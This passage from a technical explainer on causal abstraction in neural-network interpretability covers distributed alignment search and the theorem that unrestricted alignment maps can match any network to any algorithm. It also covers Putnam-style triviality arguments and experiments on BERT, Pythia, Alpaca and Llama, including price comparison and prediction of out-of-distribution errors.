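| Removing those that vary least | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging neurons | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing neurons at random | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Removing those that vary least | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |
| Merging neurons | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |

With 256 neurons left, the best method scores 0.990 under mild swaps and 0.689 under severe ones. With 128 left, the severity of the swaps also changes which of the two methods scores higher. Scores also depend on how agreement is measured. In a separate comparison under severe swaps, Asiaee reports a score of 0.674 when counting matching predictions and 0.578 when comparing predicted probabilities.

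Asiaee uses two kinds of bound. The simpler one depends only on the number of swaps. If that number is fixed in advance at 1,000, the margin is about ±0.043 at 95% confidence. Researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks convincing, which requires a wider margin. A version of the bound that allows for this gives a margin of ±0.046 after 5,000 swaps, compared with ±0.019 if the number is fixed in advance.

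The other bound also accounts for how much the results vary. It is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets against each possible value of the true score, and it rules out any value against which the gambler has multiplied the original stake by 20. In Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to confirm a high score.

Several differences between methods were too small to confirm. With 128 neurons left and severe swaps, the lead of 0.010 in the table is far smaller than the margin of 0.046. With 256 left, merging beat random removal by 0.033 in a direct comparison. That difference is within the simpler bound's margin of 0.067, so the methods could be equally good under that bound, but it exceeds the betting bound's margin of 0.016, which confirms that merging did better.

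Asiaee also compared sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small by how much of the model's normal behaviour they restored. The scores ranged from 0.959 to 0.972, a spread much smaller than the simpler bound's margin of about 0.070. The betting bound's margin of about 0.005 is still too wide to separate the sets of 9, 11 and 13 heads (0.970, 0.971 and 0.972). All these comparisons come from Asiaee's own experiments, so they don't overturn any particular ranking in earlier work, but similar gaps reported without a margin deserve the same caution.

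The bounds cover only sampling error. As Asiaee points out, they don't show that the explanation captures the network's causal structure. They also hold only if each trial uses freshly drawn inputs. The million swaps in each BERT experiment reused the same 1,000 examples, so they carry much less information than a million independent trials.

Searching for the best location adds another source of error, because the highest of many scores is probably partly due to luck. Asiaee suggests, as one remedy, dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. For 154 candidates with 1,000 independent swaps each, this widens the simpler bound's margin from 0.043 to 0.066.

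## Same-or-different judgements: when any network can be matched to any algorithm

The searches in BERT assumed that each variable of the algorithm has its own place, at one token position in one layer. But a network can spread a variable over many neurons and use the same neurons for other variables. Swapping the activations of a group of those neurons then changes parts of several variables at once, so the test fails even if the network follows the algorithm.

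Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They used the two-pair task from the first section, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Unlike the hand-built network in that section, theirs had three hidden layers and learned the task from examples. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network answered correctly for objects that were not in its training examples.

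The candidate explanation was again that the network computes B1 (whether the first pair matches) and B2 (whether the second pair matches), then compares them. Geiger and colleagues searched the first layer for groups of neighbouring neurons that behaved like B1 and B2. The best groups had an interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps that produce the algorithm's answer) of 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

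### How distributed alignment search works

A much smaller network from the same paper shows what can go wrong. It receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

- h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
- h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
- The answer is "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8

The factors are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. The network's output is correct for all four inputs. The obvious algorithm stores the two inputs in two variables and checks whether both are 1. With (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source, swapping the first variable makes both variables 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". Swapping h1 in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

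If we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees before the swap, the base becomes (0,1) and the source becomes (1,1), so swapping the first coordinate gives (1,1). Rotating this forward by 20 degrees gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, whose sum of 1.88 means "true". Swapping neurons agrees with the algorithm in 30 of the 32 possible swaps, while swapping rotated coordinates agrees in all 32.

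In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the layer's activations in both runs.
3. Multiply both lists of activations by a rotation matrix R.
4. In the base's rotated list, replace the coordinates that belong to the variable with those of the source.
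5. Multiply the result by the inverse of R, put it back into the network, and let the network finish.
6. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring the two closer.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to the formula

new h = R⁻¹(K R h_base + S R h_source)

where S keeps only the swapped coordinates and K keeps only the others. The network's own weights never change. The training also never compares the rotated coordinates with B1 or B2 directly, since it only uses the answers that the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) spells out the hypothesis behind the method: after the change of coordinates, the activations split into one block per variable and a remainder that does not matter for behaviour.

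### What the rotation revealed

These are the scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer, when the search could use its largest blocks of coordinates:

| What was matched | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2, learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| B1 only, learned rotation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, learned rotation | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
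| B1 and B2, best groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| B1 and B2, neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Each learned score is the best of three runs, measured on the swaps used for training. In the first layer, the two relations fit perfectly, although groups of neurons had failed there. The third row shows the scores for another algorithm that solves the task by storing only the first object and doing all the computation in the final step. These scores were no better than guessing. The natural interpretation was that the network computes the two relations in its first layer and has combined them by the later ones.

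A perfect score can still mislead about what a variable contains. Geiger and colleagues therefore learned a second rotation inside the block for B1 to look for the identity of the first object. They found no sign of it (0.51), so the block seems to hold the relation itself. They also tested a BERT model on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A block in layer 9 behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second, but a second rotation recovered the first word's identity from it with scores of 97% to 98%. The block held the two words, and something later in the model could work out the relation.

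They also ran the search on untrained networks, which perform at chance on the two-pair task. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer gives the search many accidental mechanisms to choose from. Even with a rotation, the search can therefore find structure that training did not put there if the layer is wide enough.

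Looking for variables with a rotation makes sense if networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations, or more generally as flat subspaces of it, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) distinguishes this hypothesis from superposition, which adds that the directions do not simply coincide with the axes of single neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the idea to work on neural networks in the 1980s and note that most current studies of language models assume it. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a series of symbols can store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in the series in the vector's length. Several symbols then share the same line, and no flat subspace holds one place by itself. In 2025, however, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language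 model had been shown to store non-linearly.

### A theorem for unrestricted maps

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, which is an invertible change of coordinates applied before the matching. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. For each layer, there is a map under which every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts, as long as the swapped values come from runs on real inputs, possibly with earlier swaps.

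The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
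- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, even though it sounds the most demanding because a network could easily discard information. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a trained two-pair network, ten times over, and never found two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

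The idea of the proof is easiest to see when each object in the two-pair task is 0 or 1, which gives 16 inputs. Suppose a network has different activations for each input. We can number the inputs by reading them as binary, so (1,1,0,1) is 13 and (1,0,0,0) is 8. The alignment map gives the activations for input 13 the code (13, 13, 13) and those for input 8 the code (8, 8, 8). The first coordinate belongs to B1, the second to B2, and the third is the spare.

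On ordinary runs the match is automatic, because any coordinate identifies the input and the state map can look up the input and calculate B1 or B2 from it. A swap of B1, with 13 as the base and 8 as the source, produces the code (8, 13, 13). No ordinary input has this code, so the alignment map can assign it to any activations that ordinary runs never produce. The code contains everything needed to run the algorithm. Input 8 has a mismatch in its first pair and input 13 has one in its second, so the output should be "yes". The map therefore assigns the code to some unused activations that make the rest of the network output "yes".

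For the map to be invertible, each mixed code needs its own unused activation. There are always enough, because the codes are countable, while uncountably many activations lead to any given answer. If an activation gives a clear "yes", activations close enough to it also give "yes", and even a tiny region of real-valued activations contains uncountably many points. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinate to carry forward the information that later variables need.

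In this construction, the alignment map computes the algorithm, and the network only has to respond to the result. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, because the map needs complete knowledge of both the activations and the network. The theorem establishes that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on other inputs.

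### Matching networks that cannot do the task

To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated the two-pair experiment with no map (swapping neurons directly), with a linear map equivalent to a rotation, and with a reversible neural network. Each layer of a reversible network splits the list of numbers in half, adds to the first half amounts computed from the second, and then adds to the second half amounts computed from the updated first. Subtracting the same amounts in the opposite order undoes the layer, so the map is invertible however complicated the added amounts are. Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 1,280,000 swaps and scored them on 10,000 new ones.

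With linear maps, the earlier pattern appeared again: the match for B1 and B2 got worse in deeper layers. With the reversible network as the map, the best scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. The claim that the network holds the two relations in its first layer but not in its third therefore depends on the kind of map used.

The maps also worked on untrained networks, where the most complex map scored over 80% in the best of five runs. During training, simpler maps gradually caught up.

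The theorem's last assumption, that the network solves the task, is needed only for ordinary runs. Every test example in these experiments contained a swap, so the network's own wrong answers never entered the score. An untrained layer still contains the information about its input in scrambled form. The map can compute from it whether each pair matches, and its inverse can turn the swapped result into activations that happen to trigger the right answer. The network only needs to have some activations that lead to "yes" and some that lead to "no".

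The third algorithm, which stores the first object, was an exception: its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the reversible network could reach over 99% on those same swaps. When trained on the full set, it never got above 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on, so it probably lacked the capacity. The trained network also makes the map hard to learn, because its third layer still holds information about individual objects, but only in very small differences between activations. Among inputs with the same values of B1 and B2, the closest activations in that layer are only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values.

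Sutter and colleagues also built networks whose algorithm they knew. The task uses three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm checks "first and middle" and "middle and last", and answers "yes" if either holds. Another checks "middle" and "first or last", and answers "yes" if both hold. They trained one network to follow the first algorithm under swaps in its second layer, and another to follow the second.

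With linear maps, each network matched its own algorithm almost perfectly in that layer. The other algorithm scored about 75% on the first network and about 65% on the second. With the reversible network as the map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks. This is the clearest evidence against unrestricted maps, because one of the two explanations of each network was wrong by design and the scores could no longer be used to tell which.

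### Who received the mango?

The same thing happened in language models. Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the correct next word is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The answer is B in the first case and A in the second.

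Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. But when the map was a reversible network and the swaps were made at the middle layer, the algorithm matched untrained versions of all four models with a score of 100%. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of such small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract.

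As the model learned, simpler maps could achieve high scores. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network used as the map gave near-perfect scores at every stage, including before training. With four layers, the score dipped at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and a linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

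These maps were hard to find. For the smallest untrained model, the error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training runs of the largest model, they found no good match for one of the trained models, although it had learned the task. They suspect they had not tuned the map's training well enough.

### Rocks, walls and automata

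Philosophers had argued over a similar result for decades. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object carries out any computation, if all that requires is a match between the object's states and the computation's. Suppose we record the complete physical state of a rock lying in the sun at six successive moments. The rock warms up and its atoms move, so the six states r1 to r6 are all different. We want to show that the rock runs the program of a traffic light.

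| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
| Traffic light | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

We define "green" as being in state r1 or r4, "amber" as r2 or r5, and "red" as r3 or r6. Under this map, the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. The laws of physics take it from r1 to r2 and from r4 to r5, so we can say that "green" leads to "amber". John Searle made a similar argument in 1992 about a wall that runs a word processor.

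David Chalmers replied that a computation consists of more than one run. A real traffic light might have a button that turns it red early, and its program specifies what happens if someone presses it. Our map covers only the six states that occurred and has nothing to match the button. Chalmers therefore required the right counterfactuals, meaning that the object must also respond correctly to inputs and in states that did not occur. He also required separate parts. If a program's state consists of several variables, each must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect each other as the variables do. A single label for the rock's complete state does not meet this second requirement.

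The theorem of Sutter and colleagues satisfies both requirements, at least formally. Every swap tests what would have happened if one variable had been different, and under the right map every result is correct. Each variable also has its own coordinate, which a researcher can change without changing the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger version of the triviality argument.

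The theorem does not apply to the rock, which has no answers to get right. It also covers only swaps of values that real inputs can produce. Its "parts" are a weaker notion than one might want, because each coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer, by any rule that keeps the map invertible.

### A circuit that settles its answer early

The rival circuit from the first section shows on a small scale how a map can supply causal structure that a system lacks. The circuit's answer is a copy of D2, and D1 has no effect on it. The state map of Geiger, Harding and Icard translates the two variables as follows:

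| D1, D2 | B1, B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |

Every row on the left has its own row on the right, so the translation is invertible. The traces match on all 16 inputs, but ordinary interventions do not correspond. Changing D1 does nothing where changing B1 would change the algorithm's answer. In the other direction, fixing D2 at 1 forces the translated B2 to equal B1 on every input, and no fixed setting of B1 or B2 does this in the algorithm.

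We can instead use the translation as an alignment map and swap the translated values. The base (1,1,0,1) gives D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, which translate to B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. The source (1,0,0,0) gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, which translate to B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. Moving the source's B1 into the base gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 0. We translate this back with the third row of the table and get D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, so the circuit answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The circuit and the algorithm now agree on all 256 combinations of base and source, compared with only 128 when we swapped D1 directly.

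The circuit is unchanged and still never compares B1 with B2. The translation back makes that comparison and writes the result into D2. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the equivalent operation on the circuit itself. Holding B1 at 1 means fixing D1 at 1 and replacing D2's rule with one that checks only whether the second pair matches. This alters the circuit far more than overwriting a value does.

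No linear map can do the same. Suppose D2 is 0 in both the base and the source, but D1 differs. The algorithm then predicts that swapping B1 turns the answer from "no" to "yes", whether D1 goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. D2 would have to rise in both cases to produce that change. Under a linear map, a swap that raises D2 in one case lowers it by the same amount in the other.

### Which maps should count?

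The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This restriction excludes the trick in the rival circuit, and it led to the correct judgement on the two networks whose algorithm was known. In the largest Pythia model, the linear score also followed the model's accuracy during training much more closely than the non-linear scores did.

This restriction needs a justification that the experiments alone cannot supply. Sutter and colleagues' dilemma is that a linear search misses a variable the network stores non-linearly, and so wrongly rejects a correct explanation, while an unrestricted search can match the network to any algorithm. They say their results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot give a formal reason. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute part of the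 solution.

A second option is to take the complexity of the map into account. Large probes raise the same difficulty, as in the Karel experiments. Researchers have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting how much information it takes to describe the probe and its errors, but none of these methods became the accepted solution. For alignment maps, a researcher could at least report the score for several sizes of map. In the untrained Pythia model, the only map that worked was a large reversible network, so the map itself may have been doing the task. But the theory gives no limit on how complex a map can be before its score stops counting as evidence.

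Geiger, Harding and Icard take a more relaxed view. They think an explanation should tell us how to control a system, and a successful alignment map does. It specifies which change to the activations will make the network behave as though the first pair had matched, and lets us make that change without disturbing the other variables. They see the theorem as partly good news because it guarantees such controls for any network that solves the task. If we only want to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they are inclined to accept that the network implements the algorithm.

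Geiger, Harding and Icard demand more of an explanation when it is supposed to predict what a system will do next. Suppose a child solves the two-pair task with shapes and faces, and we conclude that the child compares the two relations. We would then expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down. That prediction is reasonable only if the child's own way of recognising "same" extends to arrows, and a map that we constructed from the child's responses to shapes and faces gives no reason to think it does. They think linear maps may be preferable here because such maps are more likely to pick out states that the network itself uses, though they expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system.

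One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this view. In their main language-model experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they tested with different names, even the complex map failed on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, it still scored 100%, and the linear map scored reasonably well. New inputs separated the two models where the original test could not. New inputs are not a complete safeguard, since the map that scored over 80% on an untrained two-pair network was also tested on objects it had not encountered in training. That test was mild, though, because those objects came from the same random source as the training objects.

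Work from 2026 still allows many maps but adds conditions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the fact that invertible translations can be chained, so if an algorithm is an abstraction of a network, it is also an abstraction of any invertible redescription of that network. This is convenient for proofs, but it also means the definition alone gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another.

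*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the map between a network and its explanation is not unique. The paper counts a layer as a representation only if there are linear maps into and out of it that never lengthen a vector. Such maps cannot magnify small differences, but a map that recovers the individual objects in the two-pair network might need to, because some inputs with the same B1 and B2 are only 0.0003 apart in the third layer.

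## Price comparison in Alpaca: whether a matched algorithm predicts new behaviour

An explanation of how a model works should also hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability at Scale*, when they first applied distributed alignment search to a large general-purpose language model. They chose Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Alpaca is long out of date, but the experiment is still a good example for later ones to follow.

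Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise, then gave the item's price. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99, and the two bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range. Even within that range, Alpaca was right only 85% of the time.

### Four ways to check a price

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which always give the correct answer:

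- Left Boundary: one variable records whether the price is above the lower bound, and the final step does the rest.
- Left and Right Boundary: one variable records whether the price is above the lower bound, another whether it is below the upper bound, and the answer is yes if both are true.
- Mid-point Distance: one variable holds the midpoint between the bounds, and the answer is yes if the price is no further from it than half the distance between them.
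- Bracket Identity: one variable holds both bounds, and the final step checks whether the price lies between them.

Suppose the base prompt has a price of 7.00 and bounds of 2.00 and 6.00, and the source has a price of 0.50 and bounds of 1.00 and 5.00. Both answers are no, because the base price fails only the upper-bound check and the source price fails only the lower-bound check. If we copy the result of the upper-bound check from the source into the base, both checks are true and the base's answer changes to yes.

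By contrast, copying the midpoint leaves the answer at no, because the source's midpoint of 3.00 is 4.00 away from the base price, and half the distance between the base's bounds is only 2.00. Copying the pair of bounds also leaves the answer at no, because the base price of 7.00 is not between 1.00 and 5.00. For each algorithm, the search looks for a part of Alpaca's activations where swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

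### Learning how much to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activations, but the researcher must choose in advance how many rotated coordinates each variable gets. Alpaca has 4,096 coordinates at each token position in each layer, so trying every number would take thousands of searches. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns that number along with the rotation.

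During training, it mixes the base and source values of each coordinate instead of choosing one or the other. The source value gets a weight m between 0 and 1, and the base value gets the rest. In a block that runs from boundary a to boundary b, the weight of coordinate k is

m = σ((k − a)/β) × σ((b − k)/β)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If the block runs from 0 to 300 and β is 50, coordinate 100 has a weight of 0.87 and coordinate 350 a weight of 0.27. If β is 5, the weights are practically 1 and 0. The weights change smoothly with the boundaries, so gradient descent can move the boundaries to wherever the swaps work best. β shrinks during training, and at the end every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

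In successful searches, a variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400.

### How the four algorithms scored

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at token positions from just before the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best score for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Best interchange intervention accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
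| Left Boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms are compatible, since Left Boundary just leaves out one of the checks. Left Boundary may score higher only because one variable is easier to match than two. The checks appeared most clearly around layer 10, shortly after the price, and later at the last position of the prompt.

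The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker than it appears from the scores. The search did not cover the positions where Alpaca processes the bounds, so it could have missed a midpoint or a pair of bounds stored there.

### New bounds, extra text and different answers

Wu and colleagues then kept the rotation they had learned on one set of prompts and tested it on others.

| Test prompts | Alpaca's accuracy | Best interchange intervention accuracy |
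|---|---|---|
| Bounds of 2.51 and 5.51, after training on 5.49 and 8.49 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly | 0 | 0.71 |

The match was worse in the top layers at the last position when the answer words were "True" and "False", so Alpaca seems to convert the checks into specific answer words only at the end. Wu and colleagues infer from the last row that Alpaca probably makes the same checks on prompts it gets wrong and narrowly misses the right answer.

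The changed prompts also exposed false matches. In the first layer of an untrained LLaMA, the search found blocks with scores of up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It also found a block that made the untrained model favour the words "dog" and "give". The scores for yes and no fell to zero on every set of changed prompts and on a second untrained model.

### Larger models and other tasks

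Researchers have since applied the method to newer models and many other tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports perfect scores for Boundless DAS on Pythia models, using a block of about 29 coordinates in a model with 70 million parameters and about 12 in one with 1.4 billion. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a single coordinate per variable to study grammar in several languages. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) covers a task similar to price comparison, in which the amounts have units. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public benchmark for interpretability methods, with four tasks and five models.

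The results are often less clear than in Alpaca. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) compares three accounts of how models choose pronouns. In Llama-3.1-8B, two scored 0.78 and the third 0.74, so the search could not rule any out. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) looks for a representation of numbers that text and images share. Swapping a block of 32 coordinates gave the predicted answer only about 31% of the time, and doubling the block raised this to about 34%.

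*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) responds to the theorem that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. It uses only linear maps, counts only the margin by which a learned block beats control swaps, and checks whether the block also works on other types of cases.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Wu and colleagues showed that the same block still works when the prompt changes, but they did not show which prompts Alpaca will get wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict such errors, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five tasks: comparing prices, naming the person who receives an object, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

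The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, needs a known algorithm and a block of activations for each of the algorithm's variables. Suppose a prompt gives a price in pounds, but the blocks were found using prompts in dollars. The method copies the block for the lower-bound check from the pounds prompt into several dollar prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model made the check in the usual way, the answers should change as the algorithm predicts. The method then does the same for the upper-bound check. The more often the results differ from the algorithm's predictions, the more likely the model's answer to the pounds prompt is wrong.

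Huang and colleagues compared this with two common methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other uses a probe trained on familiar prompts to tell right answers from wrong ones from the activations at the prompt's last token. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, the table shows the better-scoring version of each.

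| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recipients: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions: a distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

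The probe had done best on ordinary price prompts, scoring 0.955 compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but it evidently relied on signals that stopped working when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew as the prompts got harder. In one version of the city task, the prompt began with two examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and both methods scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and confidence scored at most 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

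The method works best when a researcher can extract the answer from the model's response. When Huang and colleagues used the probabilities of the response's first tokens instead of looking for a yes or no, the score for other currencies fell from 0.86 to 0.62, no better than the alternatives.

High interchange intervention accuracy also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Variables in early layers can have strong effects when swapped but still predict errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it makes a mistake later. If two blocks do equally well under swaps, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts errors.

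Good predictions don't require a correct causal explanation either. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks where several rules fit the familiar inputs equally well. They could use each network's attention patterns on those inputs to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. But when they disabled the parts that produced these patterns, they found that some parts suppressed the rule their patterns predicted. Successful prediction is useful in itself, but it can't replace swaps as evidence of what a part does.

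### Different algorithms for different inputs

A single algorithm may also fit only some of the inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers matched better than the other partial sums, but it still failed on many swaps.

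Pîslar and colleagues therefore let an explanation use different algorithms for different inputs. In one possible explanation, the network starts by adding the first two numbers if the first is at most 3, and the last two if the first is from 4 to 6. For all other inputs, the explanation specifies only that the network outputs the total. This last part passes every swap but doesn't describe the intermediate steps. They define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs for which it specifies more than the output.

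The method divides the inputs among the algorithms by testing swaps between every pair of inputs. For each algorithm, it starts with the inputs that have the most successful swaps and adds others until the average accuracy would fall below a chosen level. It assigns the largest of these sets to the corresponding algorithm, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

Another experiment used a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)". When every swap had to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but some pairs of algorithms covered 75% or 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, a single algorithm covered all 64. A researcher who accepts more failed swaps can therefore claim that an algorithm explains the network on more inputs.

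Part of the gain from combining algorithms is automatic, because adding an algorithm to this procedure can't reduce the number of inputs it covers. The results also don't show which algorithm applies to an input outside the tested set. That requires a rule for sorting new inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues later added one for the ten-statement task described earlier, by training a classifier to recognise suitable prompts from features of the model's activations. Among the prompts it selected, 98% of the swaps succeeded.

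Several mechanisms can also act on the same input. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Suppose the base says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Swapping the activations at the end of the prompt can then give three informative answers:

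- "Jam" if the model has stored the position of the relevant statement, which is second in the source.
- "Ale" if it has stored the name Ann, because Ann loves ale in the base.
- "Pie" if it has stored a pointer to the answer itself.

For statements in the middle of a list of 20, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. An explanation combining all three mechanisms predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement, and it also worked on much longer texts.

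### Two inputs that are always equal

An explanation can pass every swap and still be wrong about the cause if the test inputs never separate two possible causes. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a minimal example. A system has two inputs, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. The candidate explanation is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The state map matches Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, but it wrongly matches Y1 to X2.

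Suppose X1 and X2 are equal on every permitted input. The table compares the two systems on those inputs, with and without a change to the middle variable, and then on an input where X1 and X2 differ.

| X1, X2 | Middle variable | System: X2, X3, X5 | Explanation: Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | unchanged | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | unchanged | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
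| 1, 1 | set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | unchanged | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The explanation passes all four tests on the permitted inputs, although it implies that X2 drives the output. It fails when the inputs differ. According to the post, the formal definition by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has the same problem.

One reply points out that a causal model always depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any explanation and any finite set of inputs, one can construct another system that behaves the same on that set but differently on a new input. The post's author agrees, but says the main problem is that the explanation misdescribes the mechanism even where its predictions are right.

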